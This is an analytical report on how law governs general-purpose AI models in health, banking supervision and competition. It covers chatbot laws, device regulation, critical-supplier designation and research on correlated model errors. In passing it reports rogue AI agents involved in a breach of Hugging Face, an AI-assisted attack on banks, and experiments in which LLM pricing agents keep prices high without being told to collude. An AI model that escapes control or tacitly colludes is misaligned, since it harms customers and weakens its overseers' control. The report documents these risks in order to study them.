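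State legislatures have also created new duties. Covington's *FDA to Convene Advisory Committee Meeting on GenAI Mental Health Devices* (2025) names Illinois among the states that acted early. Its law of August 2025 forbids companies to offer therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. The law clearly covers a company that sells an "AI therapist", but it is less clear whether a general chatbot offers therapy when it talks somebody through a panic attack.

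California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, instead covers systems that are *capable* of meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship over several conversations. This definition plausibly includes ChatGPT, because a disclaimer does not change what a system can do. The operator must have a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide and for referring users to crisis services, and must regularly remind children to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue.

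Those duties fall on whoever offers the chatbot to the public. OpenAI both develops and operates ChatGPT, so it cannot pass them to anyone else. If a small company builds a companion app on OpenAI's model, that company is the operator and must make the safeguards work on a model it did not train. At least seven states now restrict how chatbots interact with minors, according to MLex, but they differ on enforcement.

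The FDA has the most medical expertise of these American authorities but has done the least about general chatbots. By November 2025, it had authorised more than 1,200 devices that use AI, but none for mental health. When its advisory committee met that month, the chair said the meeting would not focus on broadly available AI tools, but several speakers raised general chatbots anyway. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association described a grey area of products that companies market for one purpose and people use for another.

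In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, and comments closed on 19 October. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA's paper does not explain which functions count as devices, and that formal guidance could be months or years away. The FDA's paper would leave the maker of the finished device responsible for evaluating it. A model's developer could voluntarily give the FDA a file about the model for device makers to cite. The FDA also asks how device makers might detect and respond to a developer's updates, for instance through contracts. Such a contract would help with the faulty update in the clinic, but only if the clinic's supplier has enough bargaining power to get one. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*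 leaves open whether these ideas would need new legal powers.

In Britain, the MHRA runs the AI Airlock, a programme in which companies test AI medical products under the regulator's supervision. Its *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report* acknowledges that a manufacturer's intent does not always determine what a language model produces, especially without guardrails. This complicates a legal test based on intent. The *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report* adds that a product's behaviour can shift significantly because of the model alone, and that people may check its output less carefully as they get used to it. The findings will inform a national commission on AI in healthcare.

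The MHRA's guidance on AI scribes, which turn a conversation between doctor and patient into notes, is more practical. Many scribes run on general-purpose models. Bristows' *New MHRA guidance on regulation of ambient voice technology* reports that the MHRA expects manufacturers to design against foreseeable misuse, and considers a disclaimer such as "not for diagnosis" inadequate where better design could reduce the risk. But these duties fall on the scribe's manufacturer, and the developer of the underlying model does not take them on merely by supplying it.

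### A reference book or an adviser

A developer can reply that its chatbot resembles a medical encyclopaedia. People look up symptoms in books and search engines, some misread what they find, and no regulator approves each page. American case law gives this defence some support. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom guide. The court refused to hold the publisher strictly liable because the ideas in a book are not a product. But it distinguished books from aeronautical charts, which pilots use as technical tools, and suggested that faulty software might be treated like the charts.

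The comparison with a book works fairly well for a question such as "What are the side effects of ibuprofen?", but much less well for a long conversation. Unlike an encyclopaedia, which gives every reader the same page, a chatbot responds to one person's symptoms and fears, and may repeatedly agree with a false belief. Its developer can also change how it responds, whereas a publisher cannot change a book that has already been printed.

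That is why critics want foreseeable use to count. Foreseeability alone is too broad a test, because anyone who runs a search engine or a public library can foresee health questions. The argument is more convincing when the company knows that such use is common, the product gives personal advice, and a design change would make it safer. The MHRA already reasons in roughly this way about scribes. But device law generally imposes duties to manage foreseeable misuse only after a product has qualified as a device, so a general chatbot that never qualifies escapes those duties.

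Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, argues that treating mental health chatbots as medical devices would impose expensive rules on simple tools that help people. This concern is serious in the United States, where, by the FDA's figures, 57.8 million adults have a mental illness and many go without treatment. But the magazine bases part of its case on chatbots designed specifically for sensitive conversations. General chatbots face less medical regulation than these specialised tools because companies need not claim to have designed them for that purpose.

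### If the law judged actual use

A legislature could define medical devices by actual use instead of stated intent, so that a product would qualify once a large number of people relied on it for medical advice. ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people use for health questions each week, would pass almost any threshold. To measure that use, the regulator would need the power to demand statistics from developers, who have the conversations, and users' privacy would need protection.

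OpenAI would then have to show how well ChatGPT performs for patients, report serious incidents and assess updates before releasing them. Existing approval procedures would fit badly because they assume a product with a fairly definite purpose. One possible solution is the "competency assessment" described in the FDA's discussion paper. It is loosely based on how doctors train and qualify, with benchmark tests followed by clinical confirmation. A regulator could assess a general chatbot on a few risky tasks, such as recognising an emergency or responding to suicidal thoughts, without trying to approve everything it can do.

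Some developers would probably respond by making their chatbots refuse medical questions. That would prevent some bad answers but also deprive people of good ones, including those who can't afford a doctor. Frequent updates would also strain the regulator. At the FDA's meeting, Diana Zuckerman of the National Center for Health Research doubted that an understaffed agency could keep evaluating products that change constantly.

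Approval might even make developers harder to sue. Michael Abrams of the campaign group Public Citizen warned the committee that companies could use an FDA authorisation to shield themselves from lawsuits. The US Supreme Court set a precedent in 2008, when it held that the FDA's strictest form of approval blocks many claims under state law. Families who now rely on product liability claims could lose that option in exchange for safety checks in advance.

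A more modest reform would keep the current definition of a medical device and place a few duties on companies that know how people use their chatbots. A company that learns that many people discuss suicide with its chatbot would have to test the chatbot's responses, have a plan for emergencies and report serious harm. California's law already does part of this for companion chatbots. Extending such duties to physical health would cover the woman with the tight chest, whichever app she opened, without requiring the FDA to approve a general chatbot as a medical device. The law would still need a separate duty on developers that supply models to other companies, because the start-up behind the symptom checker can test its own app but cannot fix the underlying model.

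## Banks that depend on models their supervisors do not regulate

Like the start-up behind the symptom checker, a bank that builds an assistant on another company's model is responsible for the product but cannot fix the model. Financial regulators have worried about suppliers for longer than most regulators, because banks have depended on outside technology companies for decades. In Britain and the EU, they can now supervise some of those companies directly. The ones they have chosen so far supply cloud computing, data, networks and IT services, and none has training AI models as its main business.

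### Supervision through the bank

Besides the FCA, Britain's financial supervisors include the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England responsible for the safety and soundness of banks and insurers. Both normally examine a model through the firm that uses it. The PRA expects a bank to investigate an important supplier before signing a contract, to keep a right to information and audits, and to plan for the service stopping. If the PRA has doubts about a model, it asks the bank, the bank asks the developer, and the developer answers as far as the contract obliges it to.

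The bank also has to control the model itself. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, a letter to MPs, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, Sarah Breeden (2026), cites the model risk principles that the PRA issued in 2023. These apply to any technology but include factors relevant to AI. Under them, a bank should list its models, rank them by importance, have them tested by people who did not build them, and keep monitoring them. This works well for a credit-scoring model that the bank built, because its staff can inspect the data and the code. With a general-purpose model from an outside developer, testers can do little more than ask it questions and check the answers, and the developer may change the model soon afterwards.

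American supervisors also work mainly through banks. A 1962 statute lets them examine companies that perform certain services for banks, but Congress wrote it with bookkeeping and cheque processing in mind. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, reports that the federal banking agencies excluded agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) from their guidance over the year, while state attorneys general wanted Congress to move in the opposite direction. However, Reuters journalists Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026), in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, report that three of the agencies, including the Federal Reserve, were asking banks whether they use Chinese-developed technology and whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems.

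### How much banks know about the models they buy

The best British figures on AI use in finance come from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the Bank of England's fourth survey with the FCA. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded and 86% of them used AI, up from 75% in 2024. Generative AI accounted for 56% of the systems they reported.

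Only 105 firms completed the full survey, which included the detailed questions about agents. Of those, 80% had deployed agents, mostly to support human decisions. Forty-six percent had agents that can act within fixed rules, 22% had agents that need human approval for certain actions, and just 2% had agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9% expected to use agents within a year for the most sensitive work, such as executing trades, starting payments or approving outcomes for customers.

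Outside suppliers provided 39% of all the AI systems but a larger share, 53%, of those that firms classed as highly material, up from 35% two years earlier. In *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), the Chinese news site 凤凰网 cites a Financial Times report that only 24% of firms said they understood these outside systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances about security. If these figures are right, a bank whose supervisor asks about a model will often repeat what the developer told it.

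DIGIT also reports that the three largest suppliers accounted for 79% of cloud and computing relationships, a figure that does not cover models. In the previous edition, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the top three accounted for 44% of the model suppliers that firms named, a lower but still large share. Firms reported all of these figures themselves, and the regulators caution against close comparison between years because the respondents changed. Firms willing to complete the long version may also be keener on AI than average.

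Checking banks one at a time can miss a danger that comes from all of them together. Suppose forty banks rely on two developers, twenty on each, and every bank's emergency plan is to switch to the other developer. Each plan looks sensible to the supervisor who reads it. But if one developer's service fails, twenty banks will try to move their work to the other on the same afternoon, and it may not have the capacity. A faulty update is worse in one respect, because the service keeps running and twenty banks make the same mistake without any of them having a reason to switch. (Banks that share a model may also make similar pricing decisions, which is a matter for competition law.)

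British regulators should soon know more about which firms depend on which suppliers. From 18 March 2027, firms will have to report operational incidents and their arrangements with outside suppliers under common rules. HSF Kramer's *HM Treasury makes first designations under UK CTP regime* (2026) notes that the reports will also help regulators decide which suppliers to recommend for direct supervision.

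### Warnings about frontier models, and what has happened so far

In April 2026 Breeden told MPs that financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that put the whole system at risk, but that the risk could grow quickly. She rejected the Treasury Committee's accusation that the Bank was waiting to see what happened. By the summer, regulators were at least as worried about how attackers might use AI as about how banks were using it.

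Some new AI models are very good at finding flaws in software, the best known being Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. A bank can use such a model to find and fix holes in its own systems, but a thief could use one to find the same holes first. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, so banks that want to use it depend on the company to let them. The Chinese financial site 中财网 reported in July 2026, in *英国银行拿不到顶级AI安全模型 政府顾问紧急敲响警钟*, that only a few banks in Britain could use Mythos, mainly British branches of American banks, and that large domestic banks had no date for getting it. Anthropic said it was gradually opening the model to institutions outside the United States. Harriet Rees, Starling Bank's chief information officer and a government adviser on AI in banking, wanted Britain to build its own models and consider bringing important AI suppliers within financial regulation.

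The European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole, called frontier models "a paradigm shift for cybersecurity" on 7 July. It expects them to favour attackers in the short to medium term but eventually strengthen defences, according to PYMNTS's *Banking Regulators Warn That AI Could Threaten Financial System* (2026). It also worried that the leading developers are all outside the EU. The Bank of England gave a similar warning the same day.

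In August Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, wrote to G20 finance ministers as chair of the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators. He warned that frontier AI might change the speed, scale and economics of cyberattacks enough to undermine confidence across the financial system. *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets* (Randall, 2026) reports that the board wants coordinated protocols for the safe release and deployment of frontier models, and better means of recovery if many institutions fail at once. Financial regulators can work on recovery because they supervise the banks, but developers decide whether to release a model, and most of these regulators have no say in that decision.

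The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, goes further than the July warning. It describes cyber and operational risks as a more prominent threat to financial stability, partly because of more sophisticated agents and open-weight models, which anybody can download and run. It adds that shared technologies and suppliers are making financial firms more interconnected.

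Most of this is a forecast, and the observed incidents are fewer and smaller. Anand and colleagues describe two. The first was an attack on South Korean banks. The security company CrowdStrike said the attacker was probably in China and had help from two AI tools, Anthropic's Claude Code and a Chinese agent. If that attribution is right, the attack is direct evidence that AI helps people attack banks. In the second incident, rogue agents that OpenAI had developed were involved in a breach of Hugging Face. No bank was involved, but the breach is relevant to the fear of agents that escape control. Neither incident caused a wider financial crisis, and in November the Bank still judged the British system resilient.

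The best evidence for the danger of a shared supplier comes from an incident that did not involve AI. In July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed computers around the world, including those of banks and airlines, and caused losses of about $5.4 billion. The incident showed that one supplier's update can disrupt many firms at once. So far, there are mostly only opinions about how often AI developers will cause something similar. In the October survey, 57% of respondents rated the current risk of large-scale AI-related cyberattacks as high or severe, and 80% did so for the next one to three years. An executive at a large European bank told Reuters that major damage was possible within six months.

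Supervisors have responded mainly by asking banks to prepare. The Bank of England and the European Central Bank are pressing them to improve their recovery plans. The Bank of England is also adding AI scenarios to its cyber and operational tests and working with the AI Security Institute on frontier agents. The direction is less clear in the United States. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat wanted regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, because those policies might hinder supervision of AI-related risks.

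### How a supplier comes under direct supervision

Britain's critical third parties regime relies on designation, a formal decision that brings a named firm under a supervisor's powers. HM Treasury (2024) recounts that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee began monitoring banks' reliance on cloud companies in 2018, and concluded in 2021 that this reliance could threaten financial stability without more direct oversight. Parliament passed the law in 2023, and the detailed rules took effect in January 2025. More than a year later, no firm had been designated. Meg Hillier, who chairs the Treasury Committee, complained that the powers were "sitting unused while we remain vulnerable", according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

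The Treasury decides whether to designate a supplier, usually on the regulators' recommendation and after consulting the supplier. It can do so only if a failure or disruption of the supplier's services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system, or confidence in it. It has to consider how important the services are to essential financial activities, and how many and what kinds of firms use them. It designates a particular legal entity, not a whole corporate group. The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and covered the European or British cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle.

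The Bank, the PRA and the FCA then oversee the supplier together. HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* says they can gather information, assess the supplier's resilience, and make and enforce rules for it. The supplier must manage risks to its critical services, including those from its own suppliers and from changes it makes, and promptly tell regulators and customers about major incidents. If it breaks the rules, the regulators can censure it publicly or restrict what it provides to financial firms.

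These powers are deliberately narrow. According to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026), oversight covers only the resilience of the services a supplier provides to financial firms, and banks remain responsible for managing their suppliers. The Treasury told MPs that designation implies no judgement on the quality, security or reliability of a service, presumably to stop suppliers from advertising designation as an endorsement.

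The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires every bank, insurer and investment firm it covers to keep a register of its contracts with technology suppliers and make it available to the authorities. The three European authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets use these registers to decide jointly which suppliers are critical. They consider how badly a large failure at the supplier would affect financial services, how important its customers are to the financial system, how far those customers rely on it for critical functions, and how easily they could replace it.

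One of the three authorities then becomes the supplier's lead overseer. It can demand documents, inspect premises and recommend changes. A supplier that refuses to cooperate with an inspection or a request for information faces a penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day it refuses, for at most six months. The supplier does not have to follow the recommendations, but national supervisors can, as a last resort, make banks stop using it. A critical supplier from outside the EU, which could include an American AI developer, has twelve months to set up a subsidiary there if it wants to keep its financial customers.

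### Whether to designate an AI developer

The European authorities published their first list, of 19 suppliers, in November 2025. It includes cloud companies, telecoms operators, data providers and consultancies, but no specialist AI developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Mistral. Google and Microsoft are on both the British and the European lists for their cloud businesses, which also sell access to AI models. A supervisor might therefore be able to ask about a model that banks buy as part of a designated cloud service. This would reach the developer only indirectly, and it would not cover banks that buy the model straight from the developer.

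British officials accept that they could designate an AI developer. Breeden wrote that an AI provider could qualify if the failure or disruption of its services would endanger financial stability. In January, the Treasury Committee had asked the government to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026. After the July designations, Hillier said only that "there may come a time" to consider specific AI firms. According to HSF Kramer, the Treasury intends to designate only a small number of suppliers in total.

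The EU may be the first to supervise specialist AI developers directly. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that officials at a meeting in Paris about DORA on 2 December indicated that they expect these developers to come under direct oversight. They have not yet designated any developer.

There is a reasonable case for waiting. The survey suggests that if a popular model stopped working tomorrow, most British firms would lose help with coding, office work and decisions, but trades and payments would mostly continue. That would be expensive and annoying but probably wouldn't threaten the financial system. However, Britain took eight years to get from first examining cloud companies closely to making the first designation, and agents could take on payments and trading much faster than that. A sensible compromise would be to collect the evidence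 on developers now, so that supervisors can decide within weeks once banks depend on them for something essential.

Designation would only partly address the faulty update that reached the bank, the clinic and the shop. Three hundred misled bank customers do not threaten financial stability, so the update alone would not justify designating the developer. If the developer were already designated for other reasons, the regulators could ask how it tests changes to the service that banks use, and a repair might well benefit the clinic and the shop too. But the regulators could not demand that repair to protect patients or shoppers.

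### AIG and the supervisor that missed the danger

In an earlier failure of this kind in finance, many banks depended on one company, American International Group (AIG), and nobody supervised that dependence properly. AIG was one of the world's largest insurers. Its subsidiary AIG Financial Products sold credit default swaps, contracts in which the seller collects a regular fee and promises to pay if a loan or bond defaults. By the end of 2007 it had sold protection on about $527 billion of debt. European banks bought the largest share, because the protection allowed them to hold less capital. The contracts made each bank look safer to its own supervisor, but the protection depended on AIG's ability to pay all the buyers at once.

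Several regulators each oversaw part of AIG. State insurance regulators supervised its insurance companies, but swaps did not legally count as insurance. A 2000 federal law had placed most swaps largely outside the powers of the securities and futures regulators. The Office of Thrift Supervision, a federal agency for savings banks, supervised the whole group because AIG owned a small savings bank. The agency had authority over the derivatives business, but its expertise was in mortgages and deposits, and it did not recognize the danger in time. Its acting director accepted a share of the responsibility before Congress in 2009.

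As the value of the insured debt fell, AIG's contracts required it to give its customers cash as security, and downgrades of its credit rating in September 2008 increased these demands beyond what it could pay. AIG also lost money by lending out securities that belonged to its insurance companies, which state regulators did supervise. The Federal Reserve offered a loan of $85 billion, and the government's commitments eventually reached about $182 billion.

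One agency had power over AIG as a group and used it badly, although most of the law did not cover the company's swaps and people often describe it as beyond any regulator's reach. Giving financial supervisors authority over AI developers would similarly achieve little if they lacked the people to understand a model. The comparison is limited, however, because AIG owed its customers money and its collapse would have caused them immediate losses, whereas a bank that loses a model loses a service and may be able to have its staff do the work instead.

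### A council that can name a company

In 2010, Congress abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision and, in the same law, created the Financial Stability Oversight Council. The Treasury secretary chairs the council, which has ten voting members. The council can place a non-bank financial company under the Federal Reserve's supervision, with stricter requirements, if it finds that the company's distress, or the nature and scale of its activities, could threaten the country's financial stability. This takes a two-thirds vote that includes the secretary's.

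The council designated AIG, GE Capital and the insurer Prudential Financial in 2013, and the insurer MetLife in 2014. MetLife sued, and in March 2016 a federal judge, Rosemary Collyer, cancelled its designation. Her main reasons were that the council had not assessed how likely MetLife was to get into distress, although its own guidance called for that, and that it had refused to consider what the designation would cost the company. The government appealed, then dropped the appeal in 2018 under a new administration.

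The council lifted the other designations too. It released GE Capital in 2016, after the company had sold most of its business, then AIG in 2017 and Prudential in 2018, which left the list empty. In 2019 the council adopted guidance that made designation a last resort and required a cost-benefit analysis. It reversed much of this in 2023.

Designation has a mixed record. GE Capital probably became less dangerous to the financial system, though its parent had its own commercial reasons for shrinking it. MetLife's court victory suggests that a designation needs detailed evidence about the individual company, and a council would find it hard to estimate how likely a young AI developer is to fail. Use of the power also depends heavily on who runs the Treasury.

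Even so, a council of this kind can do more than a discussion forum, because after a designation a named regulator can demand a developer's documents whether or not the developer wants to cooperate. The Bank of England and the FCA have a forum, the AI Consortium, where firms and experts study the dangers of relying on a few model suppliers. A separate industry taskforce has published an agreed way to divide responsibility for security between AI suppliers and financial firms. Both may be useful, but a developer can ignore conclusions it dislikes.

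A power to designate also makes it easier to hold somebody responsible for failing to act. Hillier could ask the Treasury why it had not used the critical third parties regime because Parliament had given that decision to the Treasury alone. Such clear responsibility helps counter the neglect of shared problems that Buzbee described.

But the American council could not simply add an AI developer to its list. Its power over non-bank companies covers only those with at least 85% of their revenue or assets tied to financial activities. The British and European regimes can reach a developer, but only because of its importance to finance. To create a similar power for models used in banks, clinics and shops, legislators would need to write a test that includes harm outside the financial system and decide which authority takes charge of a listed developer.

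## Competing firms that use the same model

A shared model can harm people even if the service never fails and every company that uses it obeys the law. If rival lenders use the same model to assess loan applications, they may all reject the same people. If rival shops use it to set prices, those prices may stay high without any agreement between the shops. Each firm's conduct looks acceptable on its own, so the harm appears only when someone looks at all the firms together.

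### Five lenders and one applicant

Suppose five lenders each wrongly reject 10% of applicants who would have repaid their loans, and one such applicant applies to all five. If the lenders' errors are independent, her chance of being rejected by all five is 0.1 to the fifth power, or 1 in 100,000. If the lenders all use the same model in the same way and make identical errors, any applicant wrongly rejected by one is rejected by the other four, so her chance of being rejected by all five is 10%.

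A supervisor who examines lenders one at a time cannot tell whether their errors are independent or identical. If five lenders each wrongly reject 10,000 of the same 100,000 sound applicants, they make 50,000 wrong decisions in either case. When the errors are independent, they affect about 41,000 people, nearly all of whom find another lender. When the errors are identical, all five lenders reject the same 10,000 people.

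Even a small overlap in lenders' errors greatly increases the number of sound applicants who can't get a loan. If one in twenty of each lender's wrong rejections came from a fault that all five share, all five would reject about 500 of every 100,000 sound applicants, roughly 500 times as many as if their errors were independent.

### How much the errors of real models overlap

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and of 349 models to another 12,032. Two good models will often agree because both are right, so the researchers counted only questions that both got wrong. In the first set, pairs of models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. In the second set, they did so 42% of the time, compared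 with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A lender that buys from a different developer than its rivals may therefore gain less independence than it expects.

These percentages can't be applied directly to the lending example, because they measure whether two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, and a lender can make only one kind of mistake about a sound applicant. In a more comparable hiring simulation, the same researchers had 20 models score 60 CVs against 30 job descriptions, and assumed that each employer would interview its top quarter. When 20 employers used randomly chosen models to fill the same kind of job, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. That share would have been about 0.3% if the employers had chosen applicants independently of one another,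 and 75% if they had all used the same model.

*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested ten models from ten providers on 76 occupations. Each model saw a vacancy and two candidates and chose one to interview. The study counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models tended to prefer the other person. The exclusion rate was 5.6% before post-training, the later stage of training that teaches a model to follow instructions, and 17.3% after it. The rate would have been about 1% if each model had chosen by an independent coin toss, and about 50% if all ten models had been identical.

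Bone and colleagues attribute most of the increase in agreement to post-trained models being better at picking the more qualified candidate, so a person whom nine models pass over may simply be the weaker one. Candidates over 40 had an exclusion rate of 20.1%, against 14.5% for younger ones. That difference is harder to defend, because the researchers changed only names and graduation dates.

Hiring therefore seems to be well away from both extremes. Neither study tested lending, but if it is similar, the number of sound applicants rejected by all five lenders would probably be in the hundreds or low thousands per 100,000.

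Some philosophers and economists are less worried. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether a shared algorithm raises the risk of systemic exclusion. Kim and colleagues found a benefit in a simulated market where each employer could hire only one person. When all employers used the same model, the applicants who were hired got jobs they liked more, because the favoured candidates received several offers and could choose. But the number of jobs is limited, so some applicants must miss out whichever model employers use. Loans are less limited, so when every lender rejects a sound borrower, no other borrower necessarily gains.

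Markets may also correct some of the errors. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) describes a simulated freight market in which the models made extremely uniform choices on the first day, but whether this lasted depended on how prices, capacity and ratings responded. Similarly, a lender could profit by lending to people its rivals wrongly reject, if it could identify them.

### Prices that rise without an agreement

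The pricing problem is different, because the models may be doing what their users want. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) set up a market with two sellers of similar products. A separate copy of GPT-4 set each seller's price over 300 rounds. Each copy received both sellers' past prices and its own sales and profits, but not the formula that determined demand. The copies could not communicate, and their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not suggest that they avoid competing.

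Prices settled above the competitive level, meaning the prices that would result if each seller made its best response to the other in a single round. Small changes in the prompt had a large effect. When the prompt repeated that profit was the goal, the sellers' joint profit came close to what a monopolist would earn. When it mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales, prices were lower but still above the competitive level.

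The models rarely mentioned price wars in their written notes, and when they did, it was nearly always about avoiding one. To test whether such notes affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulation, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and ran it again. The agent then set substantially higher prices. The main results also held when the researchers repeated the experiment with the much newer GPT-5.2. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) examined a different kind of market, where firms sell several products and choose quantities instead of prices, and found that agents divided the products between them.

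One objection is that real competitors are less alike than two copies of GPT-4. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested this with agents based on DeepSeek-R1. Two similar agents that pursued long-term profit raised prices 22% above the competitive level. The increase fell to 10% when one pursued only immediate profit, and to 7% when one had less data about its rival. With three sellers the increase was 36%, but it was 11% with four and 3% with five. Pairing a large model with a smaller one made almost no difference, because the smaller one followed the larger one's lead.

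Mixing models from different developers does not reliably prevent collusion either. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, ran markets of four sellers with the cheapest models from four providers. Sellers that all used Claude, or all used Gemini, captured 72 to 79% of the extra profit available to a monopolist. DeepSeek sellers captured 24%, and GPT sellers captured none, but only because their prices drifted above even the monopoly level. Markets that included Gemini alongside other models were more collusive than single-model markets using the same models. Only the market with all four models was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market.

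How a shop sets up its agent also affects prices. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied sellers of identical goods in a market where the cheapest seller gets every customer. Agents that saw the full history of rivals' prices and set a new price every round could keep prices high. Agents that worked from summaries of past results and revised their pricing only every 25 or 50 rounds moved towards the competitive level when they faced each other. A developer's own tests would miss this difference, so an authority would also have to examine the shops.

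All these markets are artificial, with few sellers, no new entrants and no manager who looks at prices before they take effect. Keppo and colleagues acknowledge that companies have used language models for pricing too recently for anyone to study real markets at scale. Delta and Virgin Atlantic, for example, have adopted generative AI pricing tools, according to Fish and colleagues. The best field evidence concerns older software. A study of German petrol stations, which Keppo and colleagues cite, found that algorithmic pricing raised margins only when all local competitors adopted it. The experiments are good evidence that models can keep prices high without instructions to collude, but they provide little evidence of how often this happens in real shops.

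### Why competition law struggles

Competition law mainly forbids coordination between firms and abuse by a firm that dominates its market. In Britain, the prohibition on coordination applies only if firms make an agreement or engage in a "concerted practice", in which they knowingly cooperate instead of competing but have no formal agreement. A shop that watches a rival's public prices and independently decides not to undercut them has done neither. Lexgo's *Agentic AI* notes that purely parallel conduct is not itself unlawful but is hard to distinguish from illegal price signalling.

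This rule makes sense for people. A petrol station owner can hardly avoid noticing the price across the road, and a court could not sensibly order him to forget it. But the rule relies on coordination being difficult without a conversation, and the experiments suggest that it may be easier for language models.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) accepts that the law covers some cases much better than others. Its *AI and collusion* (2026) gives the example of two poster sellers who agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon and used software to carry out the agreement, which was plainly illegal. The law covers least well the cases in which AI systems learn to coordinate while pursuing profit, although nobody intended them to.

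### The shared supplier as a hub

An intermediate case is the "hub", a supplier through which rivals coordinate without speaking to each other. For example, hotels might all send confidential booking data to one software company, which combines it and tells each hotel what to charge.

American courts are considering a claim of this kind against casino hotels in Atlantic City. Guests allege that the hotels put private data on prices and occupancy into a program called Rainmaker and followed its recommendations about 90% of the time. In July 2026 a federal appeals court found the claim plausible, as the Taiwanese news service SUN MEDIA reported in *AI演算法定價恐涉壟斷* (2026). The court did not decide that the hotels had broken the law. Separately, a November 2025 settlement with the Justice Department required a property software company to stop using competitors' sensitive data to set rents, according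 to Baker McKenzie's *Global antitrust enforcement priorities*.

The CMA opened a similar investigation on 2 March 2026. TLT's *CMA focus on AI, collusion and competition law* reports that it concerns Hilton, IHG and Marriott, which allegedly shared sensitive information through a tool run by the data company CoStar. The CMA is also investigating CoStar, so it is prepared to pursue the supplier as well as its customers. The European Commission has said that it is conducting several investigations into algorithmic pricing, according to Slaughter and May's *CMA offers guidance on mitigating algorithm risks*.

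These cases depend on confidential data passing between rivals, but firms can use the same general-purpose model without sharing any. DLA Piper's *Algorithm to Advantage* notes that a large language model in its standard configuration works with fixed parameters. What one shop types in does not normally change the advice its rival gets, although it could if the developer later trained on customers' data. Fish and colleagues designed their experiments so that the model could not pass data between rivals in this way, and prices still rose.

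The hub theory therefore fits a company that builds a pricing product on a general-purpose model and pools its clients' data. It probably doesn't cover a developer that only sells the same model to two competing shops. Mexico's competition authority is considering a broader approach. Baker McKenzie reports that software providers there could be liable for failing to prevent collusion, even without proof of intent. If this approach were applied to general-purpose models, it might give developers a reason to test how their models behave when competing against each other.

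### Dominance and mergers

An authority could also ask whether the developer is too powerful. The Autorité de la concurrence's *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026* (2026) found that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together held more than 84% of the global market for AI agents in May. Their combined share shows that the market is concentrated, but not that any one of them is dominant. The European Commission's September guidelines (2026) treat a sustained share of 50% or more as evidence of dominance in most cases, and dominance as generally unlikely below 40%. They add that high shares may be a poor guide in fast-growing markets with short innovation cycles. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence Markets* (2026) reports significant risks in the structure of AI markets, but also signs of competition between foundation models, whose prices have fallen.

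Competition law prohibits a developer from abusing a dominant position, for example by shutting out rivals, but not from holding one. Selling every lender the same flawed model at a fair price is not obviously an abuse.

Under EU law, several firms can be dominant together, and this could in principle cover shops whose pricing agents keep prices high. White & Case's *European Commission softens its presumption-based approach in its final guidelines* notes that authorities have rarely applied this rule to tacit coordination, though the Commission says enforcement may still be warranted, for instance where firms use algorithms. But the guidelines deal with conduct that excludes competitors, whereas high prices mainly hurt customers.

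Merger control applies when companies combine, so it does not cover forty lenders that each sign a contract with the same developer. It could still preserve some variety by stopping two developers from combining. Keppo and colleagues also suggest that authorities reviewing a merger should ask whether it would give sellers the same pricing objectives. In *AI agents*, a summary of its opinion, the French authority recommends particular vigilance over large technology companies' investments in competing agent developers. These investments may fall short of a full merger.

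Market investigations are a more promising tool in Britain. The CMA says it may be able to use them to remedy coordination without establishing whether firms reached any understanding, tacit or explicit. It might, for example, restrict how pricing agents use rivals' prices. However, an investigation can take about two years, and shops may change their models several times in that period. Market investigations also deal with harm to competition, so they would be an awkward way to help borrowers whom all the lenders misjudge.

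### Who measures the combined effect

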